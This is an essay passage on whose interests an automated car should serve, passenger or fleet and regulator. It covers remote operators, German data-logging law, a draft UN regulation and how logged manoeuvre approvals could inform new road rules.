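People can't judge whether a car decided well until they know on whose behalf it was deciding. The philosopher Johanna Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem. A car could act as a proxy for its individual user, or for someone responsible for many cars, such as a manufacturer or a regulator.

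Two parties can reasonably want different things even if they care about the same outcomes. Suppose a van is blocking the road and its driver promises to leave in exactly two minutes. The car can wait, or it can take a side road that has a 10% chance of a 15-minute delay at a level crossing and otherwise no delay. The expected delay on the side road is 1.5 minutes, slightly less than the wait. A passenger with a train to catch may still sensibly prefer the certain two minutes.

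If a fleet meets this situation 10,000 times in a year, and the outcomes are independent, waiting adds 20,000 minutes of delay in total. Taking the side road adds about 15,000 minutes, with a standard deviation of 450. The side road is a gamble for one passenger, but it would almost certainly save the fleet time, so a regulator who wants to reduce total delay would choose it.

An automated car can ask its passenger whether to cross a solid line, or it can follow a central rule. Neither is a mistake. The car acts for the passenger in the first case and for the fleet or the public in the second. Asking the passenger seems better for choices that mainly affect the passenger's own time. But crossing a solid line also puts oncoming drivers at risk, so a public authority, which can take their interests into account, should set the limits within which a passenger may choose.

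A remote operator is in an awkward position between the two. The operator handles one car at a time but answers for many over a shift, and works for a company with its own interests. Training should therefore make clear whether the operator should do what this passenger would want or what would be best as a general practice.

### From logged conflicts to new rules

If operators keep approving the same manoeuvre, a regulator can decide whether to change the rule. This is slower than consulting somebody on the road, but it lets a public authority decide with more time and information.

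German law already requires some of the necessary records. Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, the keeper must store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, the vehicle's position and speed, the network delay, and all external commands sent to the vehicle. The keeper must store such data whenever the supervisor intervenes and after crashes, near misses and unplanned lane changes. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can collect the data to monitor safety and share the non-personal part with universities and public bodies for research. People with a legal claim after a crash can request the data they need.

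These records would show that a supervisor approved a crossing at 8:14 a.m., but not necessarily which other manoeuvres the car had proposed or why the supervisor preferred this one. The data would be much more useful for revising rules if each record also briefly listed the conflicting goals, the options and the main reason for the answer. The records should also include unanswered requests, because otherwise the regulator would see only the conflicts that people had time to settle.

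The draft UN regulation has a similar gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring vehicles in use than on fixed tests. Sidley, a law firm, says the manufacturer's central document is a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. But in an April 2026 comment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a vehicle that reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. A car that stopped behind a van in a tunnel might therefore count as a success, and the regulator might never learn of it.

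Suppose a city receives records showing that operators approved 1,800 of 2,000 requests to cross a solid line in a year. If most of the requests came from a dozen shopping streets, the city could add loading bays there, repaint the line or enforce the parking rules. If they came from all over the city, the legislature might allow any vehicle to cross a solid line around a stationary obstacle when the road ahead is clear. Human drivers would then have the same permission as automated vehicles, rather than being held to a stricter rule.

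The high approval rate alone would not justify such a change. Operators may have approved the crossings because their employer wanted the cars to keep moving. A year without a crash would not be enough either. With no crashes in 1,800 crossings, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence only that the risk of a crash was below about 1 in 600 per crossing, which would be an alarming rate for passing a parked van. The regulator would also need records of near misses, such as oncoming drivers having to brake hard, and complaints from people outside the car.

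The institutions for this work partly exist. The German Ethics Commission suggested that an independent public body evaluate the lessons from such situations, and the British Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Keeping this work separate from prosecution is sensible because a supervisor who expects punishment for an honest account will probably write a less honest one.

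Germany's motor transport authority told parliament's researchers on 27 April 2026 that no vehicle in the country held a level 4 operating licence, although cities were running trials. The 2021 law sets out in detail who may approve a crossing, but it therefore hasn't yet been tested in regular service.
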